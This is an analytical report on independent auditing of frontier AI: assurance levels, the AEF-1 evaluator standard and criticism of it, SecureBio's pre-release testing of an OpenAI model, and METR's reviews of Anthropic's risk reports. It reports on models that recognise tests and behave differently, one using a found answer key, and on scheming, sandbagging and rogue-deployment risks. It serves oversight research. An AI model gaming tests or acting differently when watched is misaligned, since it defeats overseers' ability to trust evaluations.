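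Government certification did not keep credit-rating agencies strict before the 2008 financial crisis, as Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Banks paid for the ratings and could take a risky package of loans to a more compliant agency. Penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl is criticizing Fathom's proposal for licensed verifiers, but the objection applies to any oversight board that waits for a disaster before it acts. Repeating a sample of audits would reveal careless work sooner, but it would not reveal a bad test, because two competent auditors can apply the same flawed test and agree on a misleading result.

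### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that a new model's safeguards are adequate for internal use, where engineers want to use it as an agent that writes code and runs experiments on the company's computers with little supervision. The company restricts what the agent can access, and a monitoring system alerts staff to suspicious actions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that outside assessors start with monitoring, permissions and security controls, and the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended.

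At AAL-1, the auditor would test the model through an API and check whether it tries to exceed its permissions or avoid monitoring. The company would supply a description of its controls, and key staff would explain who approves internal use. The auditor could report that the model made no such attempts in the tests and that the description had no glaring gaps. The auditor would still have only the company's word that monitoring covers every internal use.

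At AAL-2, the auditor would read samples of the monitor's logs, reports of past incidents and the decision to approve this model. They could also instruct the model to attempt forbidden actions and count how many the monitor caught. Interviews would help establish whether engineers ever bypass the controls. Documents alone are not enough, according to the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Krywko quotes him in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* as saying that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. Even a good set of interviews could miss a research team that runs the model unmonitored if that team was outside the sample.

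An AAL-3 auditor would have a full list of internal deployments and could check it against the company's use of computing power. The auditor would see alerts as they arrived and review exceptions to the policy when managers granted them. If the company connected the agent to a sensitive new system, the certification would need a review to remain valid.

At AAL-4, auditors would plan for the possibility that the company was giving them false logs. They would want tamper-evident records, hardware checks that confirm what the machines are running, and surprise visits. Several teams with no shared dependencies would have to confirm the findings.

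Each step makes the facts more certain, but none defines "adequate". AAL-4 auditors might establish beyond serious doubt that the monitor caught 95 of 100 planted violations. They would still need to know whether five misses are tolerable and whether the model's own violations would look like the planted ones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no criteria for frontier AI are both accepted and sufficiently detailed, and that existing laws generally require companies to have safety policies but specify little about what those policies must achieve. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has asked a group of experts to advise in November 2026 on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

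### Too little to audit against

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the discussion has started in the wrong place. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) is about loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human direction. An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be false. Cotra thinks companies' claims about this risk are too general to verify, and that no company has made public claims covering all the important questions. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests.

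Cotra accepts that verifying commitments is valuable, but she thinks the greater need is for new evidence about how large the risk is, what companies do about it and how well their methods work, because the industry cannot agree on sound standards without it. Outside investigators would work much as scientists do, forming hypotheses, finding ways to test them and publishing as much evidence as possible. Other companies could then try the methods that seemed to work. Outside scientists, who have much less to gain from faster development than company employees do, could join the debate, and readers could tell whether an investigator had been competent and whether they had been too friendly to the company.

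Publication would thus do part of the job Brundage and colleagues give an oversight board. The two proposals differ most over confidentiality. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the company's board and senior executives receive the full report, while the public may see only a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. A summary can work in financial auditing because accounting rules determine how a company reports its profit. When experts disagree about what a test result means, readers of a summary have to trust the auditor's scientific judgement as well as their honesty. Cotra grants that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR withheld its own prompts and code when it reported on the Hugging Face incident.

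More ambitious audits may also be harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Results have more sources of variation when an audit covers a larger system rather than one model, and more again when it covers several interacting agents. Brundage and colleagues want audits to widen in much this way, because serious risks can arise from how the parts work together. An AAL-3 auditor could therefore have far better access than an AAL-1 auditor and still be less sure what a test result means.

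Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that results from test settings carry over well to other settings. But he told NPR that researchers have fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. His view suggests that auditors can rely on some measurements now, provided someone makes the case for each one.

### When models recognise tests

Auditors usually assume that a model will behave in real use much as it did when tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models were asked to classify 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76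 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

Part of this skill may be superficial. The tests leaned towards short questions and the real sessions towards coding, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the format. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so their results don't show whether a model would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated the ability in 37 open models, so it is not confined to commercial systems.

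*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects much of the separate evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and had then found and used the answer key. In another study, Anthropic detected internal signs of test recognition on about 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced it.

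The auditor's identity may also affect how a model behaves. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) found that some models respond differently when they infer that the user is a known AI researcher or works for certain AI organisations. They can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the user. An evaluator working inside a developer under their own name could be such a user.

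Vishwarupe and colleagues define the resulting error precisely. If P_T is the rate of some behaviour in tests and P_D is its rate in real use, the Evaluation Differential is

ED = P_T − P_D

In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs, and the limit for real use is 10 percent. The model seems to pass comfortably. But if the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20, and

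P_D = P_T − ED = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25

The true rate is 25 percent, two and a half times the limit. Repeating the test would only measure the 5 percent rate more precisely. To measure the difference between the two rates, the auditor needs a second set of runs that closely resemble ordinary use, but some tasks exist only as tests and have no ordinary use to resemble.

In this example, the developer ran the test it had promised and reported the result accurately, and an auditor who repeated the test would also find 5 percent. The developer carried out its policy without achieving the policy's purpose, a failure known as means-ends decoupling. The higher assurance levels offer limited protection here because they chiefly guard against people who hide what they know, and this developer is unaware of the problem. From AAL-2 onwards, Brundage and colleagues do ask auditors to check whether models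 are deliberately underperforming. In January 2026, they also expected that auditors would need protection against sophisticated deception by machines, but thought this was at least a few months away.

Researchers have not agreed on how to audit models that may recognize when they are being tested. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. When Anthropic published case studies from its own audits, it chose runs with no statement from the model that it was being tested, but warned that this check was far from sufficient.

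### What auditors can establish now

Auditors can check many important claims without a validated measure of scheming, such as whether a company kept its monitor on, ran the tests it described, followed its release procedure and included bad results in its report. In the internal-use example, they can largely check the agent's permissions and the monitor's coverage from records, and only the claim about alignment depends heavily on unsettled science. That is a good reason to begin auditing before the science is finished, and GovAI recommends that developers start hosting embedded assessments now.

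The measurement problem also affects bad findings less than good ones. If an auditor gets a model to write working attack code, the model can write it, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore treat a claim that a model can do something as stable, provided the auditor doesn't also claim how often it would happen in use. A claim that some behaviour is rare, or stays below a limit, is less well supported once researchers have documented that the model behaves differently in tests and in use. So auditors may have good grounds to refuse approval long before they have equally good grounds to give it.

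Auditors who check only procedures may approve complete records of work whose value nobody has examined, a risk Michael Power described. Careful wording reduces this risk. AAL-2 evidence can support a statement that the company followed its approval procedure and monitored the uses the auditor sampled. It can support the word "adequate" only if the company has defined adequacy and someone has shown that the tests measure it. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditing has long had an "expectations gap", because the public takes a clean audit as a guarantee against fraud but auditors promise less. The names of the levels could create a similar gap in AI, since a customer may easily read "very high assurance" as a description of the model's safety.

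## AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, in use

Readers of an audit need to know both how much the auditor could see and whether the auditor was free to report it. AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) sets out evaluators' own minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it on 4 December 2025.

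Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The chair is Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance. The Forum planned to release AEF-1 at its public launch in San Diego, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* event page advertised as the debut of a network "working in the public interest". The Forum's twelve members include organisations that now examine OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside, so the people who wrote AEF-1 also have to follow it.

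Four months earlier, developers had published their own account of outside assessment, the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). AEF-1 covers the same work from the evaluator's side. Its conditions apply to evaluators, so a developer cannot pass or fail it, and an evaluator can meet every condition while reporting that a model is dangerous.

### What AEF-1 requires on independence

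Under section 2.2, the evaluator must be able to state that the system provider, the company whose AI is under evaluation, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and carry out a conflict-of-interest policy. Under section 2.4, they must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the particular evaluation. The section lists, among others, any equity stake that a competitor of the provider holds in the evaluator, and any staff who work for the provider or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation.

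These rules differ in strength. An evaluator that OpenAI controlled could not meet section 2.2 when assessing OpenAI, whatever it disclosed. Section 2.4 requires disclosure, so an evaluator with a conflict can comply by reporting it. An evaluation can therefore follow AEF-1 even if the evaluator had conflicts, and a reader has to look at the answers to find out whether it did.

The standard is about 19 pages long and ends with a checklist of questions on these and other conditions. Evaluators complete the checklist themselves for each evaluation. METR and Transluce have published completed checklists, and SecureBio includes a review against AEF-1 in its technical reports. Readers can compare evaluators more easily because they answer the same questions. However, each evaluator judges its own independence, and no accrediting body checks the answers.

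The AI Evaluator Forum went further on access and publication in its September 2026 letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which cites AEF-1 as one example of conditions that the industry should standardise and enforce. The letter points to early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, and concedes that "far more work will be necessary".

### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's work on an OpenAI model is the most detailed example of what an evaluator following AEF-1 can do in the time a developer allows. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October 2026, and SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November it received updated versions that were candidates for launch. It delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

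SecureBio thus had 18 days between first access and final report, and OpenAI had four more to act on the report before release. That total of 22 days is longer than the 10 to 14 days' notice that outside testers often get, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research. But SecureBio had only seven days with the launch candidates, the versions closest to the one the public received.

The kind of access mattered more than the number of days. OpenAI has two layers of protection against biological misuse. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it runs separate programs, called classifiers, that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. SecureBio received versions with both layers, a version with the classifiers switched off, and a "railfree" version with neither layer. It could therefore test what the model would do if an attacker got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI switched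 them off for a trusted customer.

One of its tests measures whether an AI agent can evade the screening that companies use to catch dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test before release, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1 percent. In some cases it replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and kept helping with the evasion method, which a user could have applied to the dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

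An evaluator with ordinary customer access would have found nothing wrong, because the classifiers blocked every request to every version with full production safeguards. The fault was in the second layer, and it mattered because the model was capable. The first version with classifiers off scored about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work with viruses, against an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. On the screening-evasion test, the railfree version scored 69.8 percent, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8 percent.

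The episode is good evidence that an outside evaluation changed what a developer did. SecureBio found a fault, OpenAI altered the model, and SecureBio tested the altered version before release. SecureBio doesn't report OpenAI's reasons for the change, but the order of events suggests that the preliminary findings were the likely cause. Their timing also helped. If SecureBio had reported the fault only in a final report, OpenAI would have had four days to fix it and SecureBio would have had no time to check the fix. A perfect score on the test that exposed the fault is weaker evidence of how the model handles other kinds of dangerous requests.

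AEF-1's contribution is harder to identify. SecureBio writes that it aims to follow the standard, along with other Forum guidelines and its own principles. It also disclosed that OpenAI had suggested ways to draw out the model's full capabilities, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. Such disclosures help readers decide how much to trust the findings. But OpenAI made the repair because of a test result, and it would have had the same reason to do so if SecureBio had never filled in a checklist.

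### One question in three reports

The most detailed public criticism of AEF-1 comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, who wrote two posts about the Forum in late 2026. The second, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), goes through the standard clause by clause. He begins with the question of whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the provider or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the provider last month, just finished a consulting contract there, or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no.

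He found examples of all but the last in or around published evaluations, and something close to the last. In November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the company. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI among other companies, credits a researcher who had come to METR from OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show that job. Transluce's report on how models respond to people in mental distress evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. One co-author had consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the company's safety document on that model.

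The three cases differ in seriousness. Someone negotiating for a job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy Anthropic while the talks continue. A former OpenAI employee may have loyalties or grudges, but also knows where to look for problems. The consultant's past work is relevant mainly because it concerned the same model, though on a different risk. None of the cases shows that an evaluator changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that any did.

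METR's "No" about Anthropic was also less misleading than it looks on its own, because METR disclosed the job talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. Section 2.4 of AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose relevant potential conflicts in general, and job talks with the company under assessment plainly qualify. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific question in the checklist would reveal such a conflict. He appears to be right, so a careless or evasive evaluator could answer every question truthfully and still leave the talks out.

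Other fields addressed this gap long ago. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper, and Bak-Coleman writes that every conflict policy he has read includes such a period. AEF-1 could add one by changing a single question, and could cover job offers by adding another. Bak-Coleman attributes AEF-1's omission to how little its authors read outside AI. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI, and about a third are to the authors' own work. Outside AI, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers conflicts of interest in about a page.

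### Money from developers' employees

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it relies on them for access and free products, and that its staff have personal ties to their employees. Transluce designed its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to meet AEF-1's requirement for a published conflict-of-interest policy. The policy reports that 6 percent of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 percent from those of Anthropic employees.

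All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. It accepts no funding that would give a donor editorial control. As of November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them if both Transluce and the developer disclose the payment. It may also accept free computing credits, and promises to disclose them in any research that uses them.

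38 percent of Transluce's revenue came from people who worked at two of the companies it might evaluate. How much this matters depends partly on the size of individual donations, which the policy does not give. If two hundred Anthropic employees each gave a little, losing any one of them would do little harm, but losing a single large donor could force Transluce to dismiss staff. The donors' motives may also differ from their employers'. An engineer who worries about AI may give because she wants someone to examine her company closely, though she may also own shares that would lose value after a damning report.

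The figures complicate Transluce's assessment of OpenAI, because employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, gave over five times as much as OpenAI's own employees. Critics could attribute a harsh report to the funding from Anthropic employees, or a lenient one to OpenAI's control over access. Transluce has committed to stating, alongside any findings about a system, whether it has received funding from the system's developer, the developer's immediate competitors or employees of either.

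Transluce bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems, rather than only requiring disclosure. The rule includes interests held through a spouse, partner or dependant, and the policy covers board members and contractors as well as employees. Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers. Staff must report other potential conflicts, and Transluce may then recuse them or put their work under extra supervision.

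The revenue figures still have a significant gap. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when they gave the money. A founder who left Anthropic with a large shareholding could donate the following week, and the gift would not count toward the 32 percent. Neither would a gift from a charitable foundation whose wealth came from an early investment in the company. The 32 percent is therefore a minimum for the share of revenue tied to the fortunes of AI developers.

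### Donors and the "revolving door"

Bak-Coleman's first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), is largely about such indirect connections. It argues that many of the Forum's members belong to one social and financial network. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move among all three kinds of organization. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and has long funded work on the dangers of AI.

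Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, an AI standards organisation. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown University research centre and ran the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy. He also co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Bak-Coleman, effective altruist donors funded both the Georgetown centre and the institute. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. The Center for Democracy & Technology is one of the few exceptions to the pattern.

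Bak-Coleman uses a test from METR's own conflict policy to judge whether evaluators with such ties are independent. The policy tells staff to write down every potential conflict in full and consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that the evaluators depended on grants from a charity funded with oil money. He suggests that most people would trust the evaluators less, even if the money reached them through a nonprofit.

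The test is good because it is much broader than any list of prohibited relationships, but Bak-Coleman's application of it is open to dispute. His diagrams show who is connected to whom, though he says that they are not exhaustive and that he built them with extensive help from AI. They don't show whether evaluators with more ties reach more favorable conclusions. He expects the reply that some of the donors have given away their shares and some of the staff have sold theirs, and answers that he is concerned with the structure and how the public will see it. His argument is therefore mainly about legitimacy. An evaluator could lack legitimacy with the public and still do accurate work, as SecureBio seems to have done on GPT-6.2 Astra.

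Excluding everyone with a connection would also leave an already small field with fewer competent evaluators. Requiring disclosure has a much smaller downside, and on this point AEF-1 is open to the objection in his second post that evaluators may rely on donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A rule requiring evaluators to ask large donors about such stakes, and to publish the answers, would let readers apply METR's test.

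### Competitors and relatives

The control rule in section 2.2 names only the system provider. As Bak-Coleman reads it, OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic without breaking the rule, and vice versa. The evaluator would still have to disclose the competitor's shares under section 2.4, but he argues that disclosure is too weak a remedy for outright control.

Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake and Goodfire applies AEF-1, Goodfire must disclose the stake but may go ahead with the assessment. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't indicate that Anthropic controls Goodfire, so the case illustrates the gap but doesn't show that anyone has abused it. A rival's investment might also make an evaluator too severe rather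 than too lenient, which is the usual worry about auditors, and OpenAI, which agreed to the arrangement, is well placed to object.

The more serious danger is that a rival with influence over an embedded assessor might learn about the unreleased models the assessor sees. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology handle a comparable problem by treating a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. The Forum's letter comes closer to that position than AEF-1 does, since the Forum holds that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. The letter is not binding, however, and does not settle whether a company may hold a minority stake such as Anthropic's.

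AEF-1 addresses direct equity held by a spouse, partner or dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and then assesses the company. Their father has invested in it, and the father's charity funds the evaluator. No specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this. The example is contrived, but in a small field it is ordinary for evaluators to have siblings and close friends at AI companies, as METR's disclosure about its staff suggests. The general duty in section 2.4 would probably cover the sister's shares. Whether it covers a friendship depends on what each evaluator considers relevant, so two honest evaluators could fill in the same checklist differently.

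After Bak-Coleman's first post, which discussed the Forum's independence without examining its rules, people involved in the Forum's work contacted him and referred him to AEF-1. That was a fair response, but it doesn't answer his second post, which is about the rules themselves. A sentence or two would close most of the gaps he identifies there, so a revised edition of AEF-1 would show whether the Forum accepts the criticism.

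### The next invitation

An evaluator who writes an unflattering report may not be invited to test the next model. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this problem. Of his five objections, this is the hardest to answer by redrafting the standard. An evaluator can sell shares or move a conflicted employee to another project, but every evaluator who works by invitation depends on being invited again. If they all disclose that dependence, the disclosure doesn't help a reader choose among them.

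The Forum has recognised the problem, and in its letter it calls for protection against retaliation by companies and for reliable funding for evaluators, even after an unwelcome finding. Stable funding would help an evaluator survive the loss of a client, but it would not restore access to that client's models. Retaliation is also difficult to prove when a company can say it wanted different expertise this time. A contract that guaranteed access to a developer's next several models would offer more protection, because the developer would have to commit before knowing what the evaluator would find.

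AEF-1 appears to have had little effect on developers so far. OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio reported a fault in the model, but in the standard's first year there has been no clear case of a developer giving an evaluator better terms after the evaluator reported too little time or access. Until there is one, the disclosures are best regarded as a record of the conditions that evaluators accepted. That record has some value, because if SecureBio publishes the same dates for each new OpenAI model, anyone can see whether the company is allowing more time. A steady improvement after public complaints would be reasonable evidence that disclosure works.

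Developers currently lose little when a checklist shows a shortfall, because the evaluation still takes place and the company can still call it independent. That label has become more valuable since September 2026, when six technology companies promised the White House that they would work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Evaluators could use AEF-1 to refuse to call an assessment independent if it fell below the standard's minimum. A developer that needed the label would then have a reason to offer better terms, unless it could hire a less strict evaluator.

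## Outside reviews of risk reports and of the Hugging Face incident

Even an evaluator that meets every condition of AEF-1 may have only the developer's own promises as criteria for judging the developer. Anthropic's promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that it first published in 2023. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and introduced regular risk reports, in which the company assesses how dangerous its models are and whether its safeguards are adequate. METR has reviewed several of these reports. It also led an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, for which nobody had written criteria.

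### How version 3.0 uses outside reviewers

Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. Each covers the company's public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. It sets out how the models might contribute to a catastrophe, what they can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers would impose much of the risk anyway.

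Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge the report's conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether these conditions hold. In other cases, Anthropic says it will work towards outside review as an experiment.

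The terms of a compulsory review are fairly strong. The reviewer receives the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must have no relatives, partners or housemates who work there. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic wants their judgements to influence the public and its employees, but a bad review has no automatic consequence, and the policy does not oblige Anthropic to delay a model that a reviewer considers unsafe.

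Anthropic also promises to have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check doesn't cover outcomes, so Anthropic could pass it with reports that were on time but poorly reasoned.

### Criteria that the company can rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that pledge with two narrower ones. Anthropic will delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. Neither pledge applies if even one close competitor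 is careless about safety.

Anthropic explains the change by saying that a careful developer that stops alone lets the least careful developers set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* accepts part of this, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, concluding in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

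The new pledges are weaker and harder to audit. Under the old text, an auditor who found a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards had found a breach. Now the auditor would also need to know how close Anthropic's competitors were and how good their safeguards were, and an auditor working at Anthropic cannot examine either. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information itself.

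Smaller revisions have changed the threshold that makes outside review compulsory. In April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), version 3.1 specified that a model must double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, illustrates the arithmetic. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is

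3 × 3 = 9

and a year at double the rate would bring

9 × 9 = 81

Version 3.4 also specified that AI tools do not cross the threshold if they only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays constant. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, which it says has been difficult to define. Its reasons are plausible, but in both cases it chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to meet. The July revision took effect a week before the cutoff date for the model assessments in Anthropic's next risk report.

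Other revisions strengthened outside scrutiny. Since late April, the Trust has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic also committed to disclosing each redaction in a public risk report. The same update reduced guaranteed access to the fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. This reduction matters because Anthropic's policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

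### Scoring companies against their promises

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy, omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and run tests in one domain that could not establish the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It changed its practice to address the omitted techniques, which it began tracking. For the other three lapses it changed the policy, for example by extending the testing interval from three months to six so that teams wouldn't rush. The policy changes may well have improved the tests, but they also made the company's next audit easier to pass.

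*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned eight commitments that companies had made to the White House into a detailed rubric, and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 of the companies scored zero. Public documents don't show whether a company that scored zero has weak security or keeps good security secret, which an auditor with inside access could find out.

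### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called the risk very low but not negligible. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed with this assessment. A reviewer in this position tests the company's argument rather than building its own, so it may overlook a danger the company never raised.

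Anthropic wrote a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold that would have required one. It also said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult. METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but asked for more analysis in places.

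METR's May 2026 review was more critical. In its first risk report under version 3.0, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software.

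METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so employees who put the chance at 1 percent and at 49 percent would give the same answer. Five employees at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learnt from correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it was a main input on whether the model crossed the threshold, and used the key table to ask about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted, based on its own experiments with software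 developers, that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

METR also objected more broadly that the report's main argument addressed only part of Anthropic's criterion, which covers dramatic acceleration of AI progress as well as full automation. A model that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction could greatly accelerate progress without automating all of it.

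METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR agreed with four of the five claims it singled out and was uncertain about the fifth, that the absence of full automation was enough to call the risk low. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. The review could therefore have gone against Anthropic, and METR had a "critical" rating it could have used to express disagreement.

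Anthropic could also veto publication, but it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none appeared. In the end, Anthropic redacted nothing. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. Version 3.0 promises reviewers more freedom than METR had here, but it guarantees a review only in the compulsory cases.

### One assessment of four developers

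METR published its own assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The report examined whether AI agents used inside these companies might begin operating outside the companies' control, which METR calls a rogue deployment. According to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence about how they control agents. METR organised its findings by means (what harm agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's controls would let them). It also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work.

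Each company received a private report and could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the public report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Outsiders can't see the private reports, so they can't check whether each company acted on what METR told it, which makes the effect of the exercise harder to measure.

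### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next assessment of Anthropic was much more thorough. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was accelerating research there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. As usual, METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for using its models.

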